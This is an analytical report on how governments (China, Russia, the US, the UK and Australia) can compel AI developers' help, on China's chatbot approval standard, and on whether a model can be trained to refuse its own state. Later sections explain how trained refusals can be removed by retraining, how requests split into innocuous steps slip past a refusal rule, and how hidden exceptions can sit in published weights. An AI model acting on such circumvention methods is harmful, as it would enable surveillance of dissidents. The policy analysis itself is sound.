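| Belarus: Edict 368 | KGB and other investigating agencies | Remote access to user databases | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| US: FISA section 702 (2024 text) | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Foreigners' communications and help in collecting them | Approves yearly rules, not targets | Can contest in the surveillance court; secret | Contempt of court |
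| UK: technical capability notice | A secretary of state | Ability to carry out warrants, including removing some encryption | A judicial commissioner | Review, then a tribunal; secret without permission | Court order to comply |
| Australia: Assistance and Access Act | Agency heads; Attorney-General for new capabilities | Technical help, including changes to software | Not for the notice itself | Courts can review it; unauthorised disclosure is a crime | Civil penalty of about A$10 million (2018 value) |

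The difference in secrecy and breadth is one of degree. All three democratic laws normally stop a company from telling its customers about a demand. Foreigners get weaker protection than citizens. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate legal remedy against American surveillance.

The court-approval column is not enough on its own to judge how well a company's users are protected. Russia requires a judge's order to intercept content, while Australia lets officials issue a notice without one. A judge's order protects users only if the judge is independent and the agency cannot collect the data without the order.

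American and British duties differ in kind from Chinese and Russian ones when a company decides to resist. Yahoo challenged orders under a short-lived predecessor of section 702 before the surveillance court in 2007. It lost on appeal in 2008, after the government had sought fines of $250,000 a day, but the papers became public in 2014. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users in February 2025, after The Washington Post had reported a secret notice. When Apple challenged the government, a tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret. Although Yahoo lost, both companies could argue before judges whom the security agencies did not control, and journalists could report the disputes without going to prison. A developer in China has no comparable procedure, and one in Russia can go to court but has little prospect of a ruling against the FSB.

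### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic publicly refused its government's terms. It had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contract terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

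In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account and treats nearly all of these facts as undisputed.

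Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even outside their military work. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days but never used the Defense Production Act.

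Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. In Washington, employees of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting the company, as did 149 former judges and several groups of former officials and officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case proceeded and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The government first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. It later conceded that the company had no access to the deployed model and argued instead that a future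 update might be "poisoned". Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a military supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives were irrelevant. It found no retaliation, since the department had kept working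 with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

The two rulings differ on what Anthropic controlled. Lin described the restrictions as contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals judges focused on behaviour trained into the model. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" further such changes, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

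On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by 3 December. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work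 for it, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

The dispute is an imperfect test of a duty to assist, because the department was a customer asking for different contract terms and no secrecy order prevented Anthropic from publishing its refusal. A section 702 directive would have restricted what the company could say far more. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet it could publish its reasons, keep trading and have two courts examine the government's evidence. A Chinese developer could not count on any of these after refusing the MSS. The September ruling also leaves American developers free to train a model to decline military tasks, though the Pentagon may treat that training as a reason to exclude the model from its supply chain.

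## What must a model do to be approved in China?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must show that the model's answers stay within the state's political limits and then file the service with the CAC. These content rules are separate from the duty to assist. They can also affect people in other countries, because developers comply partly by changing the model's weights, which they may then publish worldwide.

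### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 4 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial translation, requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. Some of the article's content bans, such as those on promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, resemble laws in many other countries. Others protect the political system, and under these a service may not incite people to overthrow socialism, undermine national unity or harm the nation's image. The Measures do not define harm to the nation's image, so that ban could cover almost any unflattering answer about China.

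Article 9 makes the provider responsible for generated content as its producer. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities, so filtering out the bad answer is not enough. The provider must also keep records of users who do something illegal with the service and report them. A user's questions can therefore reach the state without a request from an intelligence agency.

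Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms (Article 17). The phrase covers services that can influence what many people think or do. According to Dai's *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape*, an overview from the Chinese law firm Dacheng, tools that generate text for the public generally count. The process is formally a filing, not a licence, but a service that fails the assessment is not allowed to launch. Dai writes that operating without a filing can lead to suspension, removal from platforms, fines, loss of the business licence and criminal liability.

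Officials can also inspect a service. Article 19 requires the provider to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithms work, and to give the inspectors technical help.

### The national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 explains in detail how to test a model, which the Measures do not. China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to filing and testing, so a developer has good reason to treat it as compulsory. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities, state bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The figures that follow come from CSET's translation of the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

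The standard lists 31 risks. Eight mainly concern politics or public order and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers from services in sensitive fields such as medicine. Most of the list would look familiar to developers outside China, but the political and discrimination risks get the most test questions, and the political ones get the most keywords.

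Checks begin before training, when the developer takes a random sample from each source of data, such as a website, a supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect data from that source. It samples again after collection and drops any source that exceeds the limit. It must then filter all the remaining data using keywords, human checks and classification models, which sort text into categories. A developer that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio.

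The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries, with 200 or more for each political risk and 100 or more for each kind of discrimination. The developer must update it at least once a week.

For post-training, the standard suggests finding questions that draw risky answers from the model, training it on them and testing it again. It also suggests training on examples that people have labelled for safety, each approved by at least one reviewer.

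The developer must then prepare three banks of test questions, covering every language the service supports, and update them at least monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects that a cautious developer might otherwise block altogether, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Under the standard, models should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer everything else.

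| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
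| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 90% mark appears in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks are in an appendix headed "for Reference", which may give assessors some leeway.

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A company whose model falls below the mark therefore has to change the model's weights, because a filter between the model and the user would not raise the score.

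An earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024, translated by AGORA), had two stricter rules that the final standard omits. It required a company that built its service on another firm's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities, and it banned training on information that Chinese law requires companies to block. The Interim Measures still require foundation models to come from lawful sources.

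### One political question, from training to launch

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou is preparing a chatbot for filing, and some users will ask it why China has only one ruling party. The example is invented, but the limits are those of the standard.

The developer first considers training on an overseas Chinese-language forum where people argue about one-party rule. The developer's staff sample 1,000 posts and mark 70 of them as incitement against the socialist system. That 7% is over the limit, so the developer leaves out the whole forum, including the posts nobody objected to. The archive of a state newspaper passes easily. Keyword filters then remove more passages from the remaining sources, and the model learns about one-party rule mostly from writers who approve of it.

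During post-training, an employee labels a sample answer that uses the terms of China's constitution to explain the Party's role. A colleague approves it, and the developer trains the model on this answer and thousands of others.

The question then goes into the bank of questions the model should answer, because it concerns China's political system. If the assessor draws 300 questions from that bank, the model may refuse no more than 15. A similar question may also appear in the bank of 2,000, where an answer fails if the assessor finds that it contains incitement or harms the nation's image. No more than 100 of 1,000 sampled answers may fail.

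Under these marks, a developer has reason to avoid both refusals and frank criticism, so the safest answer is a fluent version of the official explanation. The standard does not prescribe that answer, but it tells developers to bring the model's statements closer to "mainstream perception", and an assessor is unlikely to fail a model for agreeing with the constitution.

A request for a leaflet urging people to end one-party rule belongs with the questions the model should refuse. In a sample of 300 of those questions, the model must refuse at least 285.

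Once the model passes, the developer completes the security assessment and files with the CAC. The checks continue after launch. Software scans what users type for forbidden content, and the developer must suspend people who enter it repeatedly. If the chatbot sharply criticizes the Party and the developer judges the answer illegal, Article 14 requires the developer to stop the answer, retrain the model and report what happened. The developer must also reassess the model after any important update.

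### Which models the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Much of what this report covers is therefore exempt.

Publishing weights on an American website for developers abroad is not, on its own, a service to the Chinese public. An American company's service that runs Qwen for American customers is not one either. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China on the same weights, that chatbot must comply, but the rules do not require the foreign copies to give the same answers.

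A bank in Shanghai that uses a model only to help its staff check contracts is also exempt. The provider of a public-facing tool with little influence on opinion must follow the content bans but, according to Dai, does not have to file the tool.

The rules also don't cover a model built privately for the state. If the MSS commissioned a model to sort intercepted messages, the model would have no public users, so its developer would not need to file it or test it on any questions. A company's filings therefore don't show what it may have built for an agency.

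A developer could make separate versions for China and the rest of the world, but there are practical reasons not to. Each version needs its own post-training and testing, which costs money in a market where companies compete on price. Separate post-training would also leave the effects of the data filtering in place, because the developer filters the text before training begins. To undo those effects fully, it would have to train the model again from the start on different data. A service that supports English must also have test questions in English, so the developer cannot confine its corrections to Chinese.

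As a result, a copy in Oslo can reflect rules that have no legal force in Norway. Mendès France found refusals and propaganda in GLM's English answers, even on Mistral's service, which is consistent with this explanation. These findings do not show which stage of training produced the answers or whether a particular rule caused them.

Some of China's domestic controls are software around the model, so someone who downloads only the weights does not receive them. For models that run on a phone or another device, these are activation through official channels, a keyword check on the device, and safety logs that the system can upload once it is online, all of which the standard requires.

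### How strictly officials enforce the rules

The standard is demanding, and companies may not follow all of it. CSET writes in an introductory note to its translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks has little time to check thousands of items by hand.

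Some of the rules are also hard to find. Two related standards, one on data labelling and one on training data, became final in April 2025, but CSET (2025) had not found a public copy of either final text by 19 December.

Public penalties have been rare for at least some kinds of violation. Dai found that cases against AI companies mainly concerned business qualifications and consumer rights, and that no company had received a penalty over personal information, data security or network security. He wrote before GB/T 45654-2025 took effect, so his account doesn't cover how officials have applied it.

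Control can be strong even when penalties are few. The authorities have most influence over a company just before launch, when it wants permission to reach hundreds of millions of people, and a company that corrects its model at that stage never appears in a list of penalties. Officials can easily test a public chatbot's political answers, and any user can report one. Requirements that officials cannot check from outside, such as how thoroughly the developer sampled its training data, are probably harder to enforce.

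### Limits on releases abroad

The content rules control what a company may offer in China. In 2026 the government also began to consider which models should leave the country.

Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Two said the talks covered both closed and more open models, though any limits might apply only to future releases. One said officials had considered making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology. Neither the ministry nor the companies responded to Reuters. The sources said officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws.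 Washington had set a precedent in June, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

At a roundtable in May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed such limits. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would require security reviews. Under the proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but the proposal has no legal force.

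Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, argued in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Beijing already had the power to limit open releases. Because it had not done so, he inferred that officials did not yet consider the risks serious enough.

The export controls proposed in October turned part of this discussion into a draft rule. Of the 23 AI technologies listed, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Besides setting thresholds for size and ability, it would restrict models based on their training data. Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of information under its data laws, could not be exported. Those trained on "important data", a broader class, would need a licence, with exceptions for data that is legally public and for small amounts used under strict conditions.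 The restriction could apply even if the data never left China and the company delivered only the weights. Foreign customers would find this hard to anticipate because developers seldom publish their training data.

The registration duty already in force helps the government see where models go. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) requires exporters to state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use. ChinaTalk found that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. It also noted that the exemption for public technology gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

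The final rules' effect on the speed of open releases depends largely on the "automatic licence" the ministry has offered for them. The ministry suggested that companies could report a release and go ahead at once, but no automatic licensing procedure exists yet for technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. He expects the ministry to monitor releases more than obstruct them, since open models are part of the leadership's AI strategy. But he warns that the system would let officials delay, block or redirect releases later.

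Colville uses DeepInfer, a program that makes AI models run faster, to show how far the draft could reach. DeepSeek published DeepInfer four days after the announcement. The draft covers tools that speed up leading models as well as models themselves, and DeepInfer supports V4.1 Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter.

None of the thresholds for frontier models concerns political content, so the draft would not by itself extend the "core socialist values" to foreign users. But a company waiting for a licence would have reason to accept an informal request to change its model. Webster suggested watching for signs that open-weight models contain limits the government requires.

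## Could a developer train a model to resist its own government?

A Chinese developer could train a model to refuse some of the work its government might want, and a carefully worded rule requiring those refusals would probably be lawful. A determined agency could still get a model that complies, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. The original training could still matter to people abroad who use a copy published before the developer received any order.

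Model-level resistance is a trained disposition to decline certain orders, even when they come from the developer or its government. It raises four separate questions: whether a developer can create it, whether the law allows it, whether it would last, and whether outsiders could believe it exists. For example, a refusal might be legal and easy to train but disappear when someone retrains the model.

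### Training the refusal

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they intend. Ball and Hackemann call these methods "purpose-agnostic tools". The training that teaches a model not to explain how to build a bomb can also teach it not to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and whoever chooses the values decides whom the model serves. Their concern is censorship, but their reasoning also implies that a developer could use the same methods to train a model not to help a government persecute people.

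One common method starts from written principles. The model answers a sample request, compares its answer with a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and the developer uses those judgements in another round of training. Anthropic published 58 such principles for Claude in May 2023, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). A developer using this method can add a rule by writing a sentence and repeating the training, which is easier than collecting thousands of new human judgements.

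The harder part is getting the model to recognise the requests it should decline. A model receives text and files and cannot check who sent them. An intelligence officer need not mention the agency, and can divide the job into steps that look like ordinary office work, such as transcribing a recording, summarising each speaker's opinions, and matching the speakers to a list of names. A rule based on the kind of work would catch more of these requests than a rule based on who is asking, but it would still miss some.

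The developer could not solve this by removing the ability. Ball and Hackemann explain that filtering the training text is the deepest way to change a model, because the model cannot reproduce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. Filtering might keep a nerve agent recipe out of a model, but identifying a dissident takes reading, comparing and matching names. A model that could not do those things would be useless to everyone.

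### Three kinds of resistance under Chinese law

Whether a developer can legally train a model to resist its own government depends on what the model is trained to refuse. No Chinese court or regulator is known to have ruled on such training, so most of what follows is inferred from the content rules and the National Intelligence Law.

The mildest version is a model that declines to help any government with repression. The content rules limit what a public service may produce, and failing to help the police is not among the 31 risks in the national standard. Violating other people's privacy is one of them, so the developer could present the refusal as a way of complying. Unlike Russia's SORM rules and Britain's technical capability notices, the intelligence law does not require a company to keep its products ready for the agencies to use. Training the model to refuse is therefore probably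 lawful if it happens before an agency demands help. After a demand, though, the company could not use the model's refusal as an excuse for not helping.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse the state's own agencies by name, for example with the rule "decline all requests from the Ministry of State Security". This would be riskier for the company and give less protection, since an officer could get around it by leaving out the ministry's name. The rule would also be written evidence that the developer meant to hinder the agency. Prosecutors could cite it in an obstruction case under Article 28, although it is unclear whether a company can obstruct a demand that nobody has made yet. The CAC could also object that the refusals harm the nation's image. A company that offered such a model to the Chinese public would probably break the rules as officials apply them. If it released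 the model only abroad, the content rules would not apply, but the risk under Article 28 would remain.

A model might go further and actively help the opposition, for example by writing leaflets calling for an end to one-party rule or advising the organisers of a banned protest on how to avoid the police. The content rules clearly forbid a public service from writing at least the leaflets. The Interim Measures would not cover a release limited to foreign users, but China's Criminal Law also punishes inciting subversion of state power, and the developer's staff live in China.

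The intelligence law would add little until an agency asked for something, but the MSS would probably take an interest in such a model anyway. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) translates the September article by the minister, Chen Yixin. In Cowhig's summary, the ministry regards cheap and convincingly human AI text as a possible threat to the Party's leadership and the socialist system.

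### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that the mildest version is possible and lawful, and still argue that nobody should rely on it. The argument has four premises:

1. The state can demand the weights, or a change to them.
2. The developer can neither refuse the demand nor disclose it.
3. Whatever a developer has trained into a model, someone else can train out.
4. Outsiders cannot check whether any of this has happened.

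If all four are true, a developer's promise that its model resists the government tells a foreign user almost nothing.

The state's power to obtain a model's weights is hard to dispute, because weights are files and the intelligence law lets officers take a company's files. If the model is open-weight, the agency can download it.

An order to retrain the public model has a weaker legal basis, because the intelligence law does not mention retraining. The content rules provide a partial basis, since they require retraining after a model produces illegal content. But a refusal to identify somebody is not illegal content on any natural reading, so the CAC would have to stretch the rule to cover one.

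How much the law's silence on retraining helps a developer depends on what the agency wants. If the agency wants a tool for its own officers, it needs only a copy of the weights and some competent engineers, so the developer's legal objections to retraining are irrelevant. But to change the version that foreigners use, the agency needs the developer to release the changed model under the developer's name, and the company's lawyers would at least have an argument against doing so.

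**Refusing and disclosing.** The premise that the company can neither refuse nor disclose is firmer on disclosure, which is banned. The company has no right to refuse either, but it has options between obeying in full and refusing outright. It could reply that the change would take months, or that foreign customers would leave if they found out. It could also offer less than the agency wants, such as the results of a single search instead of a tool that can run thousands.

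Officials have reason to accept a compromise because they want Chinese models to succeed abroad, and the discovery that one was carrying out an intelligence order would damage the whole industry. DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia's chips suggests that a company can disappoint the state on a technical matter and continue operating. But there is no public record of a Chinese AI developer bargaining with an intelligence agency, and officials could treat deliberate delay as obstruction. Bargaining might reduce or delay a demand, but the company would depend on officials continuing to tolerate it.

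A developer might try to get around the secrecy rules by announcing its policy in advance. Some American companies have published "warrant canaries", statements that they have received no secret orders, which they take down if they receive one. A published training guideline could serve the same purpose, because users would notice if it disappeared. The Chinese authorities could treat the removal as a leak, or they could order the company to leave the guideline on its website while changing the model.

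The premise that an agency could train out a model's refusals is the best supported. Post-training changes are shallower than those made before training, as Ball and Hackemann note, and further training can remove them. An agency would collect examples of requests the model declines, write answers in which it complies, and adjust the weights until the refusals stopped. The developer used the same procedure to create the refusals. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. No known method makes a refusal permanent when someone else has the weights and can keep training them.

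Some evidence seems to point the other way. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards after Japanese companies had retrained them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* likewise warns that a model's built-in political controls can survive when a local developer adapts it.

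The two findings are compatible because they involve retraining for different purposes. A company that adapts a model to Japanese customer service has no reason to include examples about Chinese politics, so the model's habits on that subject may remain largely unchanged. An intelligence agency would be trying to remove one particular refusal and could test its progress after every round of retraining. A trained refusal is therefore likely to survive retraining for an unrelated purpose, but not a deliberate attempt to remove it.

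Anyone can test an open-weight model by downloading it, asking it to identify a protester and seeing whether it declines. Users can also compare checksums, short codes computed from a file, to confirm that their copy matches the one the developer published. Testing a hosted model is less useful because the operator can replace it the next day.

Testing the public model cannot show which version an agency runs on its own computers. A modest number of questions also cannot rule out exceptions that the testers did not think to look for, a problem with every hidden function. Developers' documents seldom help much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) assessed Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time and found that the industry's earlier progress on transparency had reversed.

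Ball and Hackemann favour giving independent auditors access to training methods and data, but they concede that nobody has worked out what to do when the state is the bad actor or when the developer is beyond the reach of the law requiring the audit. They suggest developing standard tests of censorship and political bias that do not need the developer's cooperation. Outsiders would learn more about public models from such tests, but not about private ones.

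Training a model to resist its government cannot stop a determined agency from getting a compliant model, but it can still be useful. A county police officer who uses the public app has no access to the weights and may give up when the model declines. An agency that wants the public version changed has to involve the developer's engineers, and each extra person makes a leak more likely. Later orders also cannot change a published copy that someone has already downloaded, although an earlier order may have shaped it.

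### Do the premises hold in democracies?

The premise about retraining holds everywhere because it is a fact about the technology. The premise about outside checks holds nearly as well, since an American customer cannot see what a company builds for the National Security Agency either. Democratic governments can also demand some changes to technology, as Australia's law allows, and they usually keep such demands secret.

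The premise about refusal is the weakest, because a developer in a democracy can contest a demand in court, and Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. But a democratic government can still use another company's model or retrain an open-weight one itself. The right to refuse lets a developer keep its own model out of the work and spares its staff from acting against their consciences, but the people the government wants to identify may be no safer.

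### One guideline, from training to a copy abroad

In this invented scenario, a developer in Shanghai adds this sentence to its training guidelines: "Do not help any government identify peaceful dissidents."

The developer's staff write sample requests to go with the rule. In one, a user pastes in messages from a private group chat and asks who organised a candlelit vigil, and the good answer is a refusal. Other samples show what the model may still do, such as help trace someone who has sent a bomb threat or say who led a widely reported protest. The word "peaceful" causes most of the difficulty, because police who want a name can always claim that they expect violence.

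#### Filing with the CAC

The rule is unlikely to lower the model's score directly, because the assessor's tests do not cover whether the model would help the police. But it might lower the score by accident. A model trained to be cautious with questions about protesters might also refuse to say who led the student demonstrations of 4 May 1919, which official history celebrates. The model would fail if it refused too many questions like that, so the developer adds historical examples and trains it again.

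The wording is a bigger risk than the test scores. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors ask how the developer's staff labelled the training data, and a reviewer who saw the phrase "peaceful dissidents" could object that it treats opposition to the Party as legitimate. The developer might therefore change the sentence to "Do not identify private individuals on the basis of their opinions" and file it under privacy. The model would behave in much the same way, but foreign readers would no longer see a commitment about governments, and a developer that had hoped to win their trust would lose much of the benefit.

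#### A request from an agency

Six months after the launch, a provincial state security bureau wants to identify who runs several anonymous accounts supporting a factory strike. An officer asks the model through the public app, and it declines. The officer then asks it to list the unusual spellings in the anonymous posts, and after that to find the same spellings in a collection of signed posts. The model does both because neither request mentions a dissident or a strike.

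The bureau has hundreds of such cases and asks the developer for a version without the rule. The developer's lawyers find nothing in Article 14 that excludes the request. They explain that the work would take a team weeks and offer to analyse this one set of accounts instead. The bureau could accept the offer, or it could take the weights and pay a contractor to remove the refusal, in which case the developer's engineers would never see the finished tool.

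The published guideline stays on the company's website throughout. It still accurately describes the public model, and the company may not reveal that another version exists. A reader abroad would find nothing false in the guideline, but would be wrong to conclude that the Chinese state could not use the developer's technology to find dissidents.

#### The copy abroad

A trade union in São Paulo downloaded the weights on launch day, and the bureau cannot change that copy. The union can paste in an invented chat log, ask who called the strike and confirm that the model declines to answer. The rule covers any government, so the Brazilian police's own copy would also refuse them, at least until they retrained it.

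The union cannot use this test to find out what happened before the launch. If an agency had asked the developer to leave out one group, such as Uyghur activists in exile, the downloaded file would have contained that exception from the beginning, and a test about Brazilian strikers would not reveal it. The next version may also lack the rule. The union could keep the old copy, but newer models would surpass it, and members would eventually want to switch.

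### What Chinese developers publish about their models' values

No major Chinese developer is known to have published a rule like the invented one, or any statement about how its models should treat orders from the Chinese state. The closest documents are general safety commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades AI companies with a panel of outside experts. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no detailed specification of how DeepSeek's V3.2, Zhipu's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is meant to behave, in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Its November 2025 comparison had found none for the companies' earlier models. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes a rulebook of about 28,000 words that ranks whose instructions its models should follow and names human control as one of its red lines.

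Outside China, the index also found no detailed specification for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 or Mistral's Large 3. A company without a public document may still have an internal one, since the people who label training data need instructions of some kind.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The signatories include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, explain their models' limits and study the risks of advanced systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the commitments closely resemble pledges made by companies elsewhere.

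None of the six commitments mentions orders from a government. The data commitment comes closest, because it promises to protect users' privacy and restrict access to "authorized use only", but it does not specify who can authorise access. A company that handed a foreign customer's questions to the MSS under Article 14 could therefore argue that it had kept the commitment.

Some Chinese developers have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Signatories agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. According to the index, Zhipu had not published one by June 2026.

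| Developer | Detailed rules for model behaviour | Published safety framework | Chinese commitments (2024) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | None found | None found | Signed | Not signed |
| Zhipu | None found | None found | Signed | Signed |
| MiniMax | Not assessed | Not assessed | Signed | Signed |

The index's reviewers criticised DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for deferring entirely to government guidance on safety, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Their concern was systems that escape human control, but the criticism also applies to state demands, because a safety policy of following official guidance gives a company no grounds for resisting an official.

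Chinese researchers study models that disobey or deceive people. In *Import AI 422*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a report in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-replication and secret cooperation between AI systems. He found the list of dangers almost identical to those of Western companies. The researchers did not test whether models follow Party doctrine, which he notes many Chinese companies do test. By his account, the report covers misuse and loss of control, but not a government persecuting people with a model that works as intended.

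### Moving abroad

A developer that cannot refuse its government at home might move abroad. Telegram kept its encryption keys from the FSB because its managers were outside Russia. The recent experience of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, suggests that an AI company would find it difficult to move once Beijing considers it valuable.

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as building a website, with little supervision. It first developed them in China. After taking money from an American venture firm in April 2025, it moved its headquarters to Singapore. It reportedly relocated its core team and shed its staff in China (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). Meta announced in December that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

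In January 2026 the Chinese government began reviewing whether Meta's deal with Manus complied with its export and foreign investment rules. The Financial Times reported that two Manus co-founders based in Singapore were summoned to Beijing in March and not allowed to leave China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal, although Meta maintained that it had complied with the law. Manus announced in August that it would become independent again, saying it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Some users stood to lose data they had created with its agents, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

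The case concerned ownership, and the order came from officials who review foreign investment. No public account suggests that an intelligence agency asked Manus for anything. The case is relevant because of the means the government used. It could keep the founders in China once they had returned, and the company's technology came from work done there, so moving the company abroad did not put either beyond Beijing's reach.

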